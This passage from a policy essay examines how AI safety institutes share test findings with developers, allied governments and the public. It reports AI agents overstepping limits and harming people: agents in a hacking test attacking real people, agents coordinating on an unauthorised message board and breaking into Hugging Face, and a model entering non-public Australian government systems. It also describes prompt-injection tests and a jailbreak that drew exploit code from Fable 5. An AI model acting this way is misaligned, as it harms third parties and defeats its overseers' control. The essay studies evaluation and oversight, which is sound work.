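| Australia–Canada (March 2026) | Yes | Information on "evaluations" | Not mentioned |
| UK–Australia (May 2026) | Best practices for testing | Capabilities, risks and research findings | Not mentioned in the overview |
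| UK–Germany (2026) | Best practices for evaluation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| US–China (September 2026) | Expected, according to a US official | Not mentioned | Yes, with no public definition of an incident |

Although the US and China are rivals, their agreement is the only one in the table with an explicit commitment on incidents. Allied governments may feel they don't need one because their officials already talk to each other. But an informal arrangement depends on the right people knowing each other and being available when an incident happens. Australia and Canada at least agreed to name responsible officials within 30 days.

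### Joint tests

In 2024 the British and American institutes went further than their memorandum required by testing OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. They ran separate but complementary tests of Sonnet's biological, hacking and software-development abilities and its safeguards, and compared it with OpenAI models that were already public. The trials were useful practice in working together, but each concerned one developer's unreleased model, so the institutes didn't have to decide what to tell one company about another's secrets.

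CAISI and the UK institute have since shared more sensitive material. In Gray Swan's public contest to hijack AI agents, both received every successful attack, including those on competing companies' closed models.

A larger group of governments cooperates through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the network's tests of AI agents. The participants were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The US isn't on that list, although its standards agency, NIST, has publicised the network's work.

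Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while the UK institute led a separate set on cyberattacks. Singapore's set had 158 tasks, split evenly between fraud and leaks. Some were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions to steal data or send money. In a third group, the agent could cause harm by being careless, such as when it was asked to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

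The participants translated the tasks from English into eight other languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran the tasks on two models. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and human reviewers checked those judgements. This let the participants measure how often the AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers, which matters to any institute that relies on automated scoring.

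Seah and colleagues call the agents Model A and Model B, and disclose only that A is larger and closed and B is smaller with open weights. The network wanted to learn how to test agents, so results and capabilities were "not the primary focus". Leaving out the names made it easier for countries with competing AI industries to work together, but a company using Model A can't tell that the results apply to its product. For warnings, the network would need a different procedure that names the models and sends the findings to far fewer recipients.

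Singapore's tests used only simulated tools, partly to avoid accidental real-world effects. The UK institute's July 2026 test lacked this protection.

### Urgent warnings

It is unclear whether the UK institute told any allied institute about the July incident before publishing its account on 4 August. Other institutes had reason to want an early warning because they might have been running the same models with internet access. The UK institute could have sent them a short notice on the first day to tell them that agents in a hacking test had attacked real people, and to advise anyone running similar tests to check them. It probably wouldn't have needed Anthropic's or OpenAI's consent, because the notice wouldn't have named any model or revealed company secrets.

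A foreign government may also be the victim. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026, during an internal OpenAI exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a government evaluator caused something similar, it would need to contact the people running the affected system immediately. Telling only Australia's AI institute would add a step, and the institute might not know whom to call.

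Cyber agencies are often better placed to send such warnings because they have secure communications, security-cleared staff and long experience of working with each other. The US government, for example, briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. An AI institute with a serious hacking result should probably send it through its national cyber agency. This route works less well for findings that a model tends to deceive people or cheat on tests, which an AI institute is more likely to understand.

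### Classified findings

Australia and Canada specified that their memorandum doesn't authorise them to share classified information, but they have other ways to do so as members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the US, the UK and New Zealand. Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Kenya are not members. If American officials classified a dangerous result, they could send it to Canada through existing intelligence channels, but they might not tell Singapore, which led half of the network's joint exercise.

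An evaluator can reduce this problem by writing an unclassified warning before adding any intelligence. A warning such as "Several models can help with this kind of attack, so strengthen these defences" may be enough for an ally to act on. Removing secrets from a finished classified report is much harder, since every agency that contributed may have to approve the new version.

### Unequal access

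In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability. According to The New York Times, the UK institute was the only government organisation outside the US to get access for safety testing. The institute published findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

Other governments could read the published findings but couldn't check them or run their own tests. Later that month, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Britain planned to cooperate with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, and to publish best practice on evaluation at a meeting of the institutes in July. Advice on methods is helpful, but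 a country can use it to test a model only if it has access to that model.

Germany is in this position. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) write in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the country will depend substantially on what foreign partners are willing to share until its new institute is fully built up. Britain's access is not secure either, as it found in September.

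Institutes with access to a model could run tests for those without it. A German institute could send the UK institute questions about, say, attacks on German industrial software, and get back the scores. The developer would have to agree, but it would not have to give its model to another government. Germany would still have to trust the UK institute to run the test properly.

### Fear of regulators

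Pralle and colleagues give a reason a developer might refuse. Germany's institute began with staff and resources from two agencies that have enforcement powers. One of them, the Federal Network Agency, could ask the European Commission to take action against a company based on information the company had volunteered. The researchers suggest that the institute give these agencies only general findings that don't concern a particular developer.

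The European Commission belongs to the international network and also enforces the EU's AI Act, so a British evaluator that sent developer-specific results to every member would be sending them to a regulator. I think the evaluator should tell developers this before asking for their consent, even if that makes them more likely to refuse, because a company that found out afterwards might stop providing models.

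When several companies' models share a problem, a finding that doesn't name the companies is often enough for a government to act on. For example, a government that learns that "agents from at least three developers can be hijacked through email" can restrict email access for the agents its own staff use. However, a regulator can't tell from this finding which companies to investigate. That appeals to developers, but it is the finding's main weakness for the public.

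The German government also wants its institute to pass security-relevant findings to businesses and civil society. This is reasonable, but before sending the institute anything sensitive, a foreign evaluator should agree with the government on what the institute may share with those groups.

### Suspicion of favouritism

Governments may doubt a warning that benefits the sender's companies. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. The result may well be correct, but CAISI is also responsible for supporting American industry, so other countries could reasonably want independent confirmation.

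Governments can fairly easily check claims about DeepSeek's models, because the company publishes their weights. Claims that an unreleased American model is safe are much harder to check, since outsiders can't test the model without the company's permission. Governments therefore have most reason to be sceptical when another government shares reassuring results about closed models from its own country.

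Britain could face similar suspicion over Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The UK institute has a good answer, because the safety gaps it has reported include some in Google's Gemini. It could strengthen that answer by giving allies as much detail about Gemini as about competing American and Chinese models.

### The US–China channel

Sharing findings is hardest between countries that might suspect each other of an attack. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that in May 2026 the US and China were discussing a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the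 proposal didn't include controls on chip exports, one of the main disputes between the two countries.

Both governments announced the channel later that week, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements. Each has one sentence on the channel, in which the government agrees to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where China wrote "AI". The two governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

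According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release. He also described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents. China's public summary didn't mention testing. EconoTimes found that a week later there was no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents were reportable or what should happen after an alert.

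The channel may not have been working by then. On 18 November, *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) said the presidents might discuss establishing it when they met in Shenzhen that week. After the meeting, Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). New American restrictions on AI chips were also straining relations, according to *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026).

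Al-Sayed discusses a common model for the channel, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to set these up in 1987, and they operate around the clock. The centres have clear rules about what to report. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile test. AI incidents are harder to define and are not planned in advance, but the two governments could start with a narrow rule, such as reporting any case where a model breaks into a system in the other country without a human ordering it.

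A rule like that would address the most dangerous misunderstanding, in which a government mistakes a technical accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, warned that this could happen without shared criteria. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the US could quickly tell China that it was an accident, list the affected systems and describe how to remove whatever the model had left behind. The US could do this without revealing how the model works, so the developer's secrets would be fairly safe.

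China would still have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government could launch a real attack and then use the channel to call it an accident. Technical evidence, such as the internet addresses the model used and a record of its commands, would make an honest notice more convincing, but it might also reveal something about the model's abilities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. If both sides got used to reporting minor accidents accurately, they would have more reason to believe each other about a serious one.

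The arrangement Bessent described, in which each government reports incidents involving its own models, also leaves a gap when a third country runs the test. If the UK institute's agents, running on American models, had attacked a Chinese software project in July 2026, the institute would have known most about the incident, but the US would have had the channel for reporting it to China. In such a case, Britain should contact China directly and tell the US at the same time, because passing the warning through Washington would take longer and might make the incident look like an American attack.

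The channel covers incidents, so it doesn't suit most other shared findings. If the UK institute found one attack that got past the safeguards of both American and Chinese models, no incident would have occurred yet. The institute could report the weakness directly to each developer, as it would for any other company, without waiting for governments to agree.

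## Telling the public: what is published and what is withheld

After warning developers and allied governments, an evaluator must decide what to tell the public. It can publish nothing, describe a trend without naming anyone, name the models and give their results, explain how it got those results, or release full transcripts of its tests.

### From silence to full transcripts

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and it has published nothing about most of them, not even which model it tested.

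The UK institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, first published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. It generally left out company names because it was meant to show how the field was changing, not to compare companies. In one finding, testers needed about 40 times longer to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model than in another released six months earlier. The report does not reveal whose safeguards improved, although a release date may be enough to identify a model.

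The institute is more willing to name open models. When AISI estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking, it named GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and said it would test Kimi K3 the same way once anyone could download it.

The institute has also published named results for closed models, including results for Mythos six days after Anthropic announced it. Those scores became more useful when the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the hardest set of hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site. The gap is small enough to be chance, which suggests that OpenAI was selling a model about as good at these tasks as one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release, although GPT-5.5's public version has safeguards against such use. Network operators could not have learned this if the institute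 had published only a trend across unnamed models.

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results for a named model and describes each benchmark, how CAISI scored it and how it ran the model. CAISI first reproduced two of Chinese developer Z.ai's own results to rule out errors in CAISI's set-up. It also disclosed that GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI published its method but kept some of the test questions private, including those on agent hijacking.

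Neither CAISI nor the UK institute appears to have published a full set of transcripts from a frontier model. METR, an independent evaluator, did something similar in October 2025 when it released MALT, a dataset of AI agents' transcripts for research on cheating and similar behaviour. Transcripts let outsiders check the evaluator's counts, but they can also contain working attacks and the names of people a test has harmed.

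One way round this is to let trusted outsiders read the transcripts and publish what they find. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did this after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to a court complaint by the non-profit Protect Democracy, they found from about 1,300 transcripts that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and some 700 had joined the attack. They published their analysis about six weeks after the incident.

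An evaluator with a finding about several companies' models can also disclose it in stages. It could publish a warning that doesn't name the models while the developers work on repairs, name the models once every developer has finished, and explain the method when it no longer helps an attacker.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI publishes far more readily about Chinese models than about American ones. These are its main published evaluations of Chinese models:

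| Date | Model | Developer | Subjects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | DeepSeek | Capabilities, cost, security, censorship |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Capabilities, including hacking |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Capabilities, including hacking |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Capabilities, agent security, safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with the UK institute | Moonshot AI | Hacking |

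Three of the five were public when NIST announced the total of more than 40 evaluations. CAISI's predecessor and the UK institute had also published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. If the total includes those two, the public had reports on about one evaluation in eight.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. CAISI can download a Chinese model with open weights and test it without signing anything, whereas many of its tests of American models involve unreleased ones that it receives in confidence. Z.ai had also published no results of its own on hacking, agent security or safeguards, so CAISI was giving customers information they couldn't get from the developer. American companies publish at least some of these results when they release a model.

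The reports aren't uniformly hostile either. CAISI found GLM-5.2 probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

But openness doesn't explain why CAISI says so little about American models that are already on sale. To judge the safeguards of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, it ran the same tests on GPT-5.5 and several of Anthropic's Opus models, set up as the public gets them, and used those results only for comparison. Its assessment of Mythos Preview, a leading American hacking model, appears only in an appendix to the GLM-5.2 document. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, Mythos Preview completed 57.2% of the possible steps and GLM-5.2 completed 21.4%.

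The joint work on Kimi K3 is even harder to explain by openness, because UK AISI and CAISI published it four days before Moonshot AI planned to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) names Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in its text but refers to the American models only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". In a simulated attack on a company's network, those models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, against 17 for Kimi K3. The institutes also didn't name four closed models that had completed the whole attack in earlier tests, although all four were publicly available. The UK institute had already named GPT-5.5 when it reported results on the same network, so withholding the names of products on sale can't have been essential.

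Official policy is a better explanation. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to "publish evaluations of frontier models from the People's Republic of China" where appropriate. The instruction appears in a passage about censorship and propaganda that Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quoted in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick had presented the first DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. This is a double standard, although it began with a real difference in access. If CAISI found the same flaw in American and Chinese models, readers might learn only about the Chinese ones.

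Politics has also limited what CAISI publishes. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The GLM-5.2 document is dated 8 July, 29 days after the Journal's article, so either the pause was short or it didn't apply to Chinese models.

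CAISI's coverage of Chinese models has also narrowed. In 2025 NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The GLM-5.2 document has no section on this, and Khanna asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test for it in future. CAISI still publishes on methods. In November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI improves what people can do, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

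### Arguments for withholding

Publishing a result can help attackers. If an evaluator announced that a certain chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, people who wanted that help would know where to go. This is a good reason to keep the method secret and withhold the chatbot's name until the developer has repaired its safeguards. It doesn't justify permanent silence, because attackers can test each chatbot themselves. They could probably have discovered in an afternoon most of what they learned from the warning about Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code.

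Officials also worry about showing rival countries what American models can do. Under President Trump's order of June 2026, the government's hacking benchmarks and the threshold above which a model gets special treatment are classified. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts this with the EU, which publishes its criteria. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to score just below the threshold, though officials may tell developers what it is. A foreign intelligence service can buy access to a released model and test it, so withholding that model's results mostly affects people who can't run such tests, such as small businesses and local governments. The argument for secrecy is much stronger for unreleased models and for tests based on classified knowledge of weapons.

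Another risk is that an embarrassed developer will refuse to provide its next model. The UK institute's experience suggests that this risk is real but modest. The institute named OpenAI's models in its July study of cheating and its August incident report, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without the institute's tests, but probably not in retaliation.

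Early results can also be wrong. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, but the Kimi K3 assessment, published about two weeks later, listed GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same benchmark without explaining the difference. The settings may have changed. The difference hardly matters here because the leading models were so far ahead, but one like it could reverse the ranking of two close competitors. However, an evaluator that waits until it is certain may publish after a newer model has replaced the one it tested. The two institutes did better by calling the Kimi K3 results preliminary, explaining that their overall estimate of its hacking ability came from a single benchmark, and updating the page in August.

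### Arguments for publishing

Customers need evaluators' results to choose products, since few of them can run the tests themselves. NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. A company about to build a public chatbot would want to know that. In a letter from his office, the Republican senator Ted Budd similarly argued that CAISI's published research helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products and helps other researchers.

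The tested model may differ from the one a customer gets. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that results from Z.ai's online service might differ, especially on security and safeguards. It also measured the American models' hacking ability with some of their safeguards switched off. The evaluator should therefore describe the test set-up beside the score.

Publicity can push developers to fix problems, as Project Zero's disclosure deadlines have done with software vendors. But a developer under pressure may block only the published jailbreak and leave the underlying weakness in place, so the evaluator should retest with unpublished variations. Pressure is less useful for a dangerous capability, which may have no fix.

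I think the strongest argument for publication is that it lets outsiders judge the evaluator. Without it, they can't tell whether CAISI treats one company more gently than another, or whether its tests are any good. A cleared committee of legislators could check this in private, which would be a reasonable substitute if it happened. But Protect Democracy alleged that Congress hadn't seen the rules for the administration's reviews of new models, and Khanna had to ask by letter why officials had blocked CAISI's assessments.

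Secrecy is easiest to defend for working attacks and unreleased models. For American companies, CAISI has published least about overall results on products already on sale, where secrecy is hardest to defend.

### The White House's unpublished framework

The longest public fight over secrecy in AI testing is about the rules for the tests. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to write a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. Developers would give the government exclusive access to a model for up to 30 days, and selected "trusted partners" would then get it before the public. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework was also supposed to set confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. It may therefore determine whether officials can tell anyone about a dangerous finding.

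The order did not classify the framework itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received a draft of it and sent back joint edits, according to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. The official added that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" such documents "to everyone" just because they were unclassified.

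White House staff went over the framework with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, which left other developers and America's allies unsure what the framework contained. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

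On 7 August Protect Democracy requested records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) from four agencies: the Treasury, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the national cyber director's office. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) covered the framework's text and legal authority, and the names of the companies involved. It also covered the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, the clearing house for software flaws. It did not cover the classified benchmarks or threshold.

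Protect Democracy wanted a quick answer because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the records could be out of date by the end of an ordinary lawsuit. By 1 September, neither the Treasury nor the Bureau of Industry and Security had acknowledged the request, according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued all four agencies that day and asked the court to order faster processing.

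More than two dozen organisations then urged the president to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In mid-September the Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes pictures of the pages. They revealed little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report with the court. In it, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners, GOLD EAGLE's terms, and the legal authority for both programmes.

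The government's answer came on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it had declined to produce key documents despite an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter and its index of what it withheld, which came to 30 records and 60 pages:

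- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, also runs to seven pages.
- The other 28 records are mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

The government claimed that the framework was exempt from disclosure, partly under an exemption for classified national security information. Three months earlier, a White House official had described it as unclassified. The government may have classified it since, or the official may have been careless, but the government should have to explain the discrepancy. Its evidence on legal authority is also thin, because the only record it identified was the draft order. The index contains no record described as GOLD EAGLE's terms.

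When Bot Mutiny reported on the letter on 6 November, it had found no court ruling on the government's reasons. As of early December, there appears to have been no ruling or further release.

### What public-records law protects

Under FOIA, an American agency must release a requested record unless one of nine exemptions applies. The government relied on four of them to withhold the framework records, and the same four would matter in a request for test results.

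Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. An agency can classify a record after receiving a request for it, but a senior official has to be involved in each decision.

Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret. The government cited the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. That law protects threat information that companies give the government, so it more obviously fits a developer's report of an attack than rules that officials wrote themselves.

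Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information that an agency obtains from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that information counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do so too. The design of a safeguard easily qualifies. But CAISI produces the scores itself, so a company would have to argue that a score reveals something the company had supplied in confidence.

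Exemption 5 protects internal advice, including drafts and legal advice, but it generally doesn't let agencies withhold final rules they are already applying. The government also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. In 2013 a federal judge rejected that privilege for a presidential directive that officials had circulated widely within the government. Protect Democracy could argue that sharing the framework with companies discloses it even more widely.

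None of the four exemptions clearly covers a jailbreak that CAISI wrote itself if it is unclassified and contains no company secrets. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to read another exemption as covering data on where the Navy stored explosives, even though releasing the data could be dangerous. CAISI therefore has a reason to classify these jailbreaks, which would make them harder to send to the developers who need to fix the problem.

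Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has more exemptions, and many of them require officials to weigh secrecy against the public interest. This table shows which exemptions would probably apply to a tester's records in each country.

| Record | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| How a developer built its safeguard | Exemption 4 | Section 41 (confidences) or 43 (commercial interests) |
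| The evaluator's own score for a model on sale | Exemption 1 if classified; Exemption 4 is doubtful | Section 43 if release would harm the company, or 22A (unfinished research), both subject to the public interest |
| A jailbreak that the evaluator wrote | Exemption 1 if classified; otherwise unclear | Section 24 (national security) or 31 (preventing crime), both subject to the public interest |
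| Information from an intelligence agency | Exemption 1 if classified | Section 23, with no public-interest test |
| A result that an ally supplied in confidence | Exemption 1 if classified | Section 27 (international relations), subject to the public interest |

Section 23 could allow the UK institute to withhold part of a report on several companies' models. It covers information that comes from or relates to GCHQ, including its National Cyber Security Centre. If the centre contributes to such a report, the institute could refuse to release that contribution without considering the public interest.

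Both laws also let officials refuse to say whether a record exists if the answer would reveal a secret. So someone who asked for every failed test of a particular model might not learn whether there were any.

A request for information about a shared finding is also likely to be slow. American agencies normally notify a company before releasing information the company may consider confidential, and the company can sue to stop them. If a report covers five developers, any of them could delay its release. The evaluator could avoid much of this delay by writing a short public version of each finding from the start, without company secrets or a working attack, to release on request.

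## When a developer does not act: escalation and legal duties to report

A developer that receives a warning may dispute the finding, take months to fix the problem, or release the model anyway. Neither the UK institute nor CAISI can order it to do otherwise, but they can increase pressure in stages, first privately, then by telling a regulator or security agency, then by warning the public. In the most serious cases, they can ask a government to use powers they lack.

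### The escalation ladder

If the developer doubts a result, the quickest way to settle it is to rerun the test together or ask a third party such as METR to do so. Disputes about severity are harder because the two sides may agree on what the model did but not on whether it matters. The evaluator can then write to more senior people, such as the company's board, and set a date for a reply. It can also propose a partial fix, such as launching without the risky feature or only to selected customers.

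The next step is to tell another agency. The UK institute can go to the NCSC, which can warn network operators, but Britain has no regulator for frontier models. CAISI is better placed because its parent department also controls exports. Either could approach the EU AI Office. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to impose a fine for refusing of up to €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, a developer in a dispute is unlikely to let the evaluator share confidential results, so testing agreements need an exception for unresolved dangers.

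A public warning puts more pressure on the developer and lets customers protect themselves. If the developer insists on launching, the evaluator can publish its finding on launch day and leave out the method.

| Step | UK institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Private pressure | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to a security agency | Yes, usually the NCSC | Yes, including through the TRAINS Taskforce |
| Notice to a regulator | None in Britain for frontier models | The export-control bureau in its own department |
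| Public warning | Yes, and it has named companies | Possible, but senior officials have restricted its reports |
| Order to withdraw a model | No power | No power of its own, though the Commerce Department has issued one |

The launch of Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how much a voluntary system leaves to the developer. The UK institute tested the model's safeguards before release. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's account that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. The decision was Anthropic's alone, though it wasn't necessarily reckless, since the company disclosed the result and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Three days later the US government took that decision away from Anthropic because of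 a different jailbreak that another company had found.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on the same day. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and that officials had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

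Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that other companies' models were also a concern. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

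Officials spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1pm they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21pm, and both models were offline by about 10pm.

The two sides disagree about the conversations in between. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak and that "Dario refused". A person briefed on the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Anthropic was happy to discuss the concerns. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that night, that it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details of the danger. Both versions could be true if Anthropic was willing to talk but thought the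 jailbreak too minor to justify withdrawing a product.

Anthropic's later tests support its view of the jailbreak. At least eight other models could produce the same exploit code, including older Anthropic models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

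Models from at least three developers had the ability that alarmed officials, but the government acted against only one developer. An official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic found that the jailbreak had not unlocked abilities unique to Mythos, which weakens the official's explanation.

CAISI could have tried the same request on competitors' models before the order, but it had little time because the letter went out the day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. If CAISI assessed this jailbreak before the order, it hasn't published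 the result.

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process for handling such reports. The two agencies would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, grade its severity, brief other agencies and decide what to make public. Testing the jailbreak on other models would have been the most useful step in June, because it would have shown officials within days, perhaps hours, that it worked on more than one company's models.

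### The legal power behind the order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary review of new models but gave the government no way to stop a release. The Commerce Department used export law instead. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to control chip exports to China, according to Just Security.

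*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

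The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even if that person lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. On its face, the order also barred the UK institute's British staff from a model whose safeguards they had just tested. In the Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the policy researcher Helen Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it shut out allies when they needed the model for cyber defence.

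The department's legal position was weak in several places. Mayer Brown found that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. An essay in Harvard Law Review considers whether officials could instead have treated each answer from a model as an export, but notes that the letter targeted the models. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the government then lifted it within weeks, which probably left the court with little to decide.

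Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments help decide on ordinary export licences, but the bureau doesn't need their approval for an is-informed letter. The bureau can therefore act quickly in an emergency, but nobody outside the Commerce Department has to check whether the evidence justifies the letter.

### How the case ended

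On 26 June Lutnick allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the case for withdrawing the model was weak.

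Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and give officials more early access to powerful models. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The proposed scale has four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
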